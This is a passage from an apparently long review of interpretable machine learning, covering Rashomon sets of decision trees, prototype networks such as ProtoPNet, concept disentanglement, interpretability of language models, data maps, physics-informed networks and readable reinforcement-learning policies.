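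The difference matters because the theory guarantees simple models only when the set is large. The Rashomon ratio also depends on how people write the models down. Stretching part of the scale of x, or adding a duplicate of a variable to the data, can change the ratio without changing what the models can predict. Counting patterns avoids much of this problem, but the count is hard to compute and more sensitive to small changes in the data. A set that counts as large may also be a tiny fraction of all the candidates. Heile and colleagues cite estimates of only about 10⁻³⁷ per cent for a large set of trees with a margin of five percentage points.

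### Why a large set should contain a simple model

Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr gave the main argument. For example, the complicated family could be polynomials of degree ten and the simple one polynomials of degree three.

1. Assume that the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a "ball", meaning one good polynomial together with every function in the family within some distance δ of it.
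2. Assume that every complicated polynomial has a simple one within distance δ.
3. The simple polynomial closest to the centre of the ball then lies inside the ball. Everything in the ball is good, so this simple model is good too.

If four non-overlapping balls fit in the set, it contains at least four simple models. The same reasoning works for other families of models, such as trees of limited depth, if they approximate the complicated models closely enough.

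Both assumptions are hard to check on real data. A simpler family approximates the complicated one less well, so the ball has to be bigger. The argument also doesn't show how simple the good model is. It could be a tree that is simpler than a neural network but still has too many leaves for anyone to follow.

Semenova and her co-authors therefore suggested a practical test, which is to run several very different algorithms, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression. If they all perform similarly, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a long search for a small model may be worthwhile. This is an observed correlation, not a guarantee. When logistic regression does as well as the rest, the user already has a fairly simple model, so the test mainly helps in deciding whether to look for a smaller one.

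### The argument from noise

In later work, Rudin tries to explain why Rashomon sets are so often large. She starts with noisy problems, in which identical inputs can have different outcomes. If 30% of patients with identical records have a stroke, the best yes/no prediction for all of them is "no stroke", which is wrong for 30% of them.

Noise makes the measured error less reliable. The error measured on 100 such patients will typically differ from the true 30% by about √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. A complicated model can fit the noise in the sample, and then it does worse on new patients. The person building it sees the poor test results and switches to a smaller family of models, for instance by limiting the depth of the trees. A larger share of the models in this smaller family look about equally good. The ball argument then suggests that some even simpler models will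 perform as well.

One step in this argument assumes that practitioners do the sensible thing, so it fails if they don't. The amount of data also matters. With 10,000 patients, the same calculation gives 0.46 percentage points, so a complex model with a real advantage of one point would begin to stand out. Rudin's own conditions are that there is enough noise and that the simple family of models can approximate the complicated one. Neither argument proves that a particular hospital's records allow a simple and accurate model, so the hospital has to search for one to find out.

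### Listing every good tree

A computer can now list all, or nearly all, of the Rashomon set for decision trees. The set may exceed a trillion trees with only ten yes/no variables and a depth of four, according to *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025).

TreeFARMS, which Rudin's group published in 2022, extends the kind of search used by GOSDT, but keeps every tree within a set margin of the best one instead of only the best. The user has to choose the margin in advance, and if it is too wide, the program may generate billions of trees. The program also doesn't produce trees in order from best to worst, so someone who stops it early may not have the best ones.

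SORTeD, from Delft, lists the best trees first. It keeps a sorted list of solutions for each branch and combines them as needed. Suppose the left branch can add 0.10 or 0.40 to a tree's score, where lower is better, and the right branch can add 0.10 or 0.32. The best tree scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, the second 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42, and the third 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50. A user can stop after a hundred trees and know that no remaining tree is better than those.

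Both methods are exact, and in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the depth and the number of variables. PRAXIS, by Heile and colleagues, is approximate. For each possible question, it uses a fast method based on LicketySPLIT to complete the tree on both sides, and it drops the question if the total score is over budget. Suppose the budget is 110, counting errors and leaf penalties, and the quick completions score 60 on the left and 55 on the right. PRAXIS drops the question because the total is 115. If a slower search could have found a right branch scoring 48, PRAXIS has missed a tree with a score of 108 that belonged in the set. In tests, it regularly recovered almost the full set.

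All three need yes/no variables. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction by adapting ConTree's method of skipping cut-offs. In ConTree's tests, a rough choice of cut-offs only slightly reduced the accuracy of a single optimal tree, but Heile and colleagues found that it does more harm when the goal is to find all the good trees, because it can hide many of them, as well as variables that matter in some of them.

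| Algorithm | Variables | Share of the set found | Speed, as its developers report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeFARMS (2022) | Yes/no | All | The starting point for later comparisons |
| SORTeD (2025) | Yes/no | All, best first | Up to about 100 times faster than the previous best method |
| PRAXIS (2026) | Yes/no | Almost all | Orders of magnitude faster than earlier exact and approximate methods |
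| ArborEnum (2026), exact | Continuous or yes/no | All | Orders of magnitude faster than existing methods |
| ArborEnum (2026), approximate | Continuous or yes/no | Nearly all | Median speed-up of 270 times |

### Choosing a model and judging variables

Once the list exists, a user can search it for the fairest tree, or for one that leaves out a variable the experts distrust, without writing a new algorithm for each requirement or adjusting settings and retraining until a model is acceptable. This solves much of sub-problem 9.3, how to choose from the set, although people still need good tools for looking through thousands of trees. Sub-problem 9.2, how to display the set, remains difficult because there are so many trees.

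The Rashomon set is also a better guide to which variables matter than any single model. A common way to measure a variable's importance to a model is to scramble its values and see how much the loss rises. Suppose that scrambling age raises the loss by 0.08 in one good tree and by 0.01 in another. Someone with only the first tree would call age essential. Aaron Fisher, Rudin and Francesca Dominici proposed reporting the lowest and highest values over the whole Rashomon set, here perhaps 0.01 to 0.08. If the lowest value is well above zero, every good model in the family relies on that variable. The range still depends on the family, since a variable that all good shallow trees rely on might be unnecessary in a GAM.

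### Where black boxes still predict better

Other comparisons do find that interpretable models are less accurate, though often only slightly. In the 2026 test of explanation methods described earlier, the black box's AUC was 0.017 higher than the GAM's. This means the black box would rank a random positive case above a random negative one about 17 more times in every 1,000 pairs. Few lenders would notice this difference, but a hospital screening a large population might.

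A stronger challenge comes from pretrained models for tabular data. TabPFN is a neural network that its developers trained in advance on millions of artificial data sets, so it can make predictions for a new table within seconds. They reported in *Nature* in 2025 that it beat all earlier methods by a wide margin on data sets of up to 10,000 cases. On a scale where the best method on each data set gets 1 and the worst gets 0, its AUC averaged 0.939, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, a leading version of boosted trees. This scale exaggerates small differences, since the worst method gets 0 even if it is only slightly behind. The result undercuts the survey's remark that neural networks generally have no advantage on tabular data, although it does not show how many more patients a hospital would diagnose correctly.

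### Rudin's narrower claim

Rudin called the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a myth in her 2018 article, but made the claim most firmly for structured data with meaningful variables. In the survey, she and her co-authors called it a false dichotomy in machine learning generally, and cited interpretable neural networks that matched black boxes on hard vision benchmarks. They also saw no reason to think that an interpretable robotic surgeon would be worse than a black-box one.

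Rudin's 2025 essay instead distinguishes problems by how noisy they are. Breiman believed in an "Occam dilemma", in which accurate models have to be complex. Rudin replies that the Rashomon effect removes the dilemma, but mainly for noisy problems such as predicting loan defaults, which depend partly on chance. Recognizing a chair in a photograph doesn't involve that kind of chance, and in vision and language, she writes, "unimaginably complex" networks now dominate.

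The essay doesn't strictly contradict the survey, because the interpretable vision models are also large neural networks, with constraints added. But the argument from noise gives little support to these models, so the evidence for the claim about vision has to come from experiments with particular networks. The division between noisy and noiseless problems also doesn't match the division between tables and images. For example, a mammogram is an image, but using it to predict whether a woman will develop cancer in the next few years is a noisy problem.

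Rudin also thinks that Breiman saw a trade-off because his simple models were too weak. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, but he was grading trees grown by CART. She sees a large difference between those and optimised trees. The Delft comparison only partly supports her, because optimal trees were less than two percentage points more accurate than CART trees of the same depth. GAMs are probably a better answer to Breiman, since they can fit curves that a linear model misses, such as a risk of reoffending that falls with age and then levels off.

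### Are the decisions arbitrary?

A large Rashomon set can make decisions about individuals arbitrary. Two models that are each right about 80 of 100 loan applicants can disagree about as many as 40 of them, if they make their mistakes on different people. An applicant might be refused only because the lender happened to pick one model over another. Researchers have examined the same problem in predicting reoffending, where more is at stake than a loan.

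Equally accurate models can disagree about an applicant whether or not anyone lists them. A lender that trains a single black box makes the same arbitrary choice among them without seeing it. With the full set, the lender could find the applicants on whom good models disagree and have a person review those cases, or it could choose a model by a published rule. But it could also search the set for the equally accurate tree that earns it the most money, so a regulator would need to know how the lender chose its model as well as how the model works.

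## Can neural networks, data maps, physical models and learned behaviour be made interpretable?

Some image-recognition networks can now show which parts of a picture they matched with which learned examples, and they usually lose no more than a few percentage points of accuracy. It is much less certain that people understand those matches.

### How ProtoPNet recognises a bird

Challenge 4 is about models that judge a new case by comparing it with known ones. The best-known neural network of this kind is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. It learns prototypes, which are typical parts of training pictures, such as the head of one species of bird. On a data set of 200 bird species, it classifies a new photograph in three steps:

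1. A standard image network encodes the photograph as a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds between 128 and 512 numbers that describe one region of the picture.
2. ProtoPNet compares every cell with every prototype, which is a list of numbers of the same length. If d is the distance between the two lists, their similarity is log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of about 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives about 0.7. For each prototype, only the best match in the picture counts.
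3. ProtoPNet multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each species. The species with the highest total wins.

In one example, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype head of that species, and its wing had a similarity of 4.392 to a prototype wing. With weights of 1, these two matches would add about 10.9 points to the species' total.

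Training first pulls some region of each picture towards a prototype of the right species and pushes all the picture's regions away from the prototypes of other species. The method then replaces each prototype with the nearest region from a real training picture. The user therefore sees the example the network used, whereas a saliency map shows only which parts of the picture the network used.

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard networks and compared each version with the ordinary black-box network, using pictures cropped to the bird:

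| Underlying network | ProtoPNet | Black box | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

ProtoPNet beat only the two weakest black boxes. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but tripled the number of prototypes to check, and combining three black boxes would probably help them too. The accuracy figures may also be somewhat too high, because ProtoPNet's published code let accuracy on the test pictures influence training, according to *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023).

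### When the match does not look like one

ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if image regions the network treats as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, found failures in both directions. In one experiment, they added noise too faint for people to see. The network still identified the species correctly, but it matched a prototype of a bird's head to the stomach of the bird in the image.

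For the second test, they trained ProtoPNet on data in which the pictures of half the species were heavily JPEG-compressed. They then showed it uncompressed versions of test pictures from those species. The two versions look nearly the same to a person, but the similarity scores fell sharply. The network had learned to use traces of compression, and its explanations did not show this.

The compression test matters more in practice, because data from several sources often differ in compression without anyone tampering with them. It also exposes a worse fault than the survey's example of a model that relies on text on mammograms, because a doctor would notice a prototype that showed a patient number but probably not one that relied on compression. Hoffmann and colleagues made the network more robust by training it on altered pictures, but this lowered its accuracy.

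Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, reviewed 53 papers on models of this type and concluded that the gap between human and computed similarity remains unresolved. They consider the models not yet competitive with post-hoc explanation. Only one of the papers dealt with video, so sub-problem 4.1 has had little attention.

Researchers have made prototypes less sensitive to small changes in an image. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) leaves an existing image network unchanged and sorts its descriptions of image regions into a fixed vocabulary of patterns. In a test with slightly altered bird pictures, ProtoPNet's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%, and ProtoQuant's from 87.9% to 86.2%. On unaltered bird pictures, ProtoQuant scored 87.6%, against 88.4% for its black-box counterpart. On ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures in 1,000 categories,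 ProtoQuant's best version scored 82.9% and the black box 84.1%.

Steadier prototypes are not necessarily clearer. On average, only 47% of the patches that matched a ProtoQuant prototype showed the same part of a bird, about the same as for ProtoPNet (46%). ProtoQuant also spreads its evidence over many prototypes. When Janusz and colleagues allowed only ten prototypes per species, accuracy dropped to 67.2% and recovered to 86.1% only after they retrained the model.

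*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test with people. The study showed 120 participants prototypes from three methods and asked which of four regions in a new picture each one matched. Participants chose correctly 69% of the time for DisParQ, the newest method, and 60% and 53% for the other two, compared with 25% expected from guessing. People can therefore often tell what a prototype stands for, but the study did not measure whether they could spot a wrong prediction.

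Other work lets users repair the prototypes. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, a 2025 paper from Rudin's group, describes a way to find many near-optimal ProtoPNets, so that a user who rejects a prototype can immediately switch to another good model. This addresses sub-problem 4.3, how to replace a bad prototype without retraining from scratch. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users help split prototypes that mix several features.

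### What a black box saw in mammograms

Rudin's group has also used interpretability to find out what a successful black box had learned. Mirai is a neural network that estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a mammogram. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports that its concordance index, a measure similar to AUC, was between 0.76 and 0.81 in American, Swedish and Taiwanese tests. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* found only 0.63 among Mexican women. A hospital that sees such a drop has little basis for explaining it if it can't tell what the model relies on.

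Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, suspected that Mirai relied on differences between the left and right breast. They kept the part of the network that extracts features from the image, but replaced the rest with a step that compares matching regions of the two breasts and scores the difference. The simpler model had an AUC of 0.79 for predicting cancer within one year and 0.66 within five years, compared with 0.84 and 0.71 for Mirai.

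INFORMS, reporting on Rudin's keynote, described the simpler model as performing "nearly as well". The gap of 0.05 is about three times the gap between the GAM and the black box in the test of explanation methods described earlier, and it could matter in a large screening programme. The simpler model lets a radiologist see which region raised the risk and judge whether the difference there is real, but its first stage is still a neural network that nobody can read in full.

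Rudin calls the asymmetry a new imaging marker. Radiologists already compare the two breasts when they look for cancer, as *Bilateral-Asymmetry-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning for Breast Cancer Classification on Chest CT* points out. The new finding is that subtle differences between the breasts can help predict cancer years before anyone detects it.

### One concept, one neuron

Prototypes show which examples a network used, but not how information travels through it. In an ordinary network, a single neuron may respond to unrelated things. The survey shows one that reacts strongly to both dining tables and Greek-style buildings. Challenge 5 is disentanglement, which Rudin and colleagues define as the constraint that everything a layer passes on about a concept must go through one chosen neuron. If a network met this constraint for "bed" and "lamp", a user could see that it called a picture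 a bedroom because both neurons were active.

Concept bottleneck models, which predict from named concepts and let users correct them, come close to this. But a neuron can predict a concept well without isolating it. Suppose 50 of 100 photographs show both a bed and a lamp, 45 show neither, and five show only one of the two. A neuron that detects beds would correctly indicate whether a lamp is present in 95 of them, so it could look like a lamp detector even though it carries no separate information about lamps. Other neurons could also carry information about lamps through to the answer.

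Concept whitening, which Rudin's group published in 2020, acts on the whole layer. It removes the correlations between neurons, then rotates the layer's axes so that each chosen neuron responds most strongly to a set of example pictures of one concept. According to the survey, this separates concepts better than a standard network does, without loss of accuracy. But it works for only a few concepts at a time and leaves the layer's other neurons unconstrained. Constraining every neuron in a layer of 500 would require 500 sets of examples (sub-problem 5.1). The method also treats only one layer, while sub-problem 5.2 covers all of them.

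Sub-problem 5.3 is how to choose the concepts. In a data set on skin lesions, Rudin's group found that the labelled attributes might not include the one the network mainly used. Sub-problem 5.4 is how to handle the last step, from concepts to answer. A simple weighted sum is easy to read but may be too crude, and users' corrections are less effective with it than with a more complex formula.

A model can also link a concept to the wrong part of a picture. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) describes a model that ties concepts to image regions. For each labelled part of a bird or car, the researchers checked whether any of the ten best-matching concepts named that part. At least one did for 66% of bird parts and 84% of car parts. Some of the apparent failures were not errors, since "solid orange feather" may correctly describe a wing without naming it.

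### Concepts that nobody has named

Challenge 6 is to achieve the same separation when people don't know the concepts or can't list them all, as with the patterns in a new material that determine whether it blocks certain vibrations. In 2021, methods for this worked on faces, single objects and simple synthetic scenes. On photographs of house numbers, one of them found only strokes, not digits. No method had learned how parts make up wholes in data as varied as ImageNet.

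Researchers now often use sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activity accurately as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, which it also learns. Researchers then look at what makes each entry active. This method is post hoc because it leaves the original network unchanged, so it doesn't satisfy the survey's constraint. The reconstruction can also miss something the network uses.

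DisParQ instead builds the concepts into the prediction. It describes a picture with at most 16 concepts from a bank of 1,024 and assigns each location to exactly one of them. The final stage receives only these concepts, their locations and a code for how each one looks in the picture. On ImageNet it scored 83.2%, compared with 83.4% for the network it was built on, and it learned its concepts without labels. This is a large advance by the standard of 2021.

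In the same researchers' tests on a data set of labelled object parts, DisParQ scored 89.2% and the best of three sparse autoencoders scored 85.6%. Most of that gap comes from the methods using different outputs of the same underlying network. DisParQ learned to reproduce the network's summary of the whole picture, which scores 89.3% on its own, while the autoencoders worked from its descriptions of each region, which score 85.7% when averaged. Both methods scored only about 0.1 points below the output they used.

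The difference in concept quality is more informative. On a measure of whether a concept marks the same part in every picture, DisParQ scored 16.3% and the best autoencoder 9.8%, both of which are low. Without the codes for appearance, DisParQ's accuracy fell by 12.2 points, so the list of parts leaves out much of the information the model uses. Nobody has named those codes, and they may be harder to interpret than the parts. Tests like these also require labelled parts, so they don't solve sub-problem 6.1 for fields such as materials science, where the right concepts are unknown.

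### Language models

None of the ten challenges is devoted to large language models, and only two of the 53 papers in Elhadri and colleagues' review dealt with text. In her August 2026 interview with AIhub, Rudin called large language models an important direction for future work because nobody knows what interpretability means for them. A short list of prototypes or concepts might explain a model's identification of a bird, but a language model's answer can draw on grammar, facts and several steps of reasoning at once.

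Most research in this area aims to explain existing models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find millions of features in one of its Claude models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened that feature, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature affected the model's behaviour, but millions of features do not amount to an explanation a person could follow.

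In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from trying to explain networks completely, which had proved difficult, and would concentrate on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on these tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations applies to them too, because a fluent translation may be wrong.

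A few researchers train language models to be easier to interpret from the start, which is closer to the survey's approach. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI forced most of a model's connections to zero. They could then trace, for example, how a small model chose the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. Such models need far more computing power than ordinary ones of similar ability, so for now they are research tools, not replacements for commercial models.

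### Maps of data and laws of physics

Challenge 7 is about drawing data with many variables as a flat map. The popular method t-SNE turns the distances between points into probabilities that they are neighbours, then arranges the points so that neighbours stay together. It preserves little information about points that are far apart, so gaps on the map may mean nothing. With a badly chosen setting for the number of neighbours, it breaks a three-dimensional model of a mammoth into separate clumps. A biologist who saw such a clump in a map of cells might waste months on a new cell type that doesn't exist. PaCMAP, from Rudin's group, also uses pairs of points at a middle distance. It gives these pairs the most weight early on, so that the overall layout forms before the details. A third set of pairs keeps distant points apart. Rudin told AIhub that people download PaCMAP more than 25,000 times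 a month. Downloads measure demand rather than accuracy, and users still have to choose settings and work out what the positions on a map mean.

Challenge 8 concerns models that must obey known laws. Suppose a quantity f changes over time according to f′(t) = a·f(t) + b·t + c, where a, b and c are known. A researcher can train a network g to satisfy this equation by making (g′(t) − a·g(t) − b·t − c)² as small as possible at many chosen times. If a is 1, b and c are 0, and g has the value 2 but is rising at a rate of 2.5, the penalty at that moment is (2.5 − 2)² = 0.25. Many curves satisfy the equation, so a second penalty makes g start from the right value. Neither this method nor a standard solver needs measurements of f at other times, and standard solvers are often better. Grossmann, Komorowska and colleagues (2023), in *Can Physics-Informed Neural Networks Beat the Finite Element Method?*,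 found that the networks did not outperform the standard method in solution time and accuracy, though some gave answers faster once trained. Whether such networks are interpretable is also debatable. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, separate understanding a model's structure from connecting it to scientific knowledge. A network that obeys a known equation has a clear connection to physics, but its inner workings can be as hard to understand as any other network's.

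### Policies that people can read

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error. The policy determines which action to take in each situation, such as how much insulin to give a patient. Challenge 10 is to create policies that people can understand. This is harder than interpreting a single prediction, because the benefit of an action may appear only many steps later, and the agent's earlier actions determine which situations it learns from.

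The survey illustrates a readable policy with cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart must balance an upright pole by moving left or right. The agent's inputs are the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and the speed of the pole's tip. A small decision tree uses these to choose whether to push left or right. Plotting the tree's choices against the pole's angle and tip speed immediately shows that the policy treats left and right differently, even though the task is symmetrical. Many lopsided policies balance the pole well, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but an engineer could easily miss it in a neural network.

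Decision trees do less well on harder tasks. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2025) trained trees directly as policies instead of first training a neural network and then fitting a tree to copy it. On cart-pole, their trees matched a neural network's maximum reward of 500, but in a simulated moon landing they earned far less than the network. An earlier method in the survey, which wrote policies as short programs, also performed slightly worse than the networks it imitated.

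Agents that see raw images can use prototypes instead of trees. The explanation is then a typical situation that resembles the present one. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to select these situations automatically and reports a test of it in a car-racing game with two groups of 25 people. In some cases participants preferred prototypes chosen by people, but only marginally, so automatic selection could save experts a good deal of work.

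Sub-problem 10.2 is how to tell in advance whether a readable policy can perform as well as a black box. For tabular data, a user can run several different algorithms and compare their performance. Reinforcement learning has no comparably simple test, so an engineer whose decision tree performs badly can't easily tell whether the task needs a more complicated policy or the search missed a good simple one.
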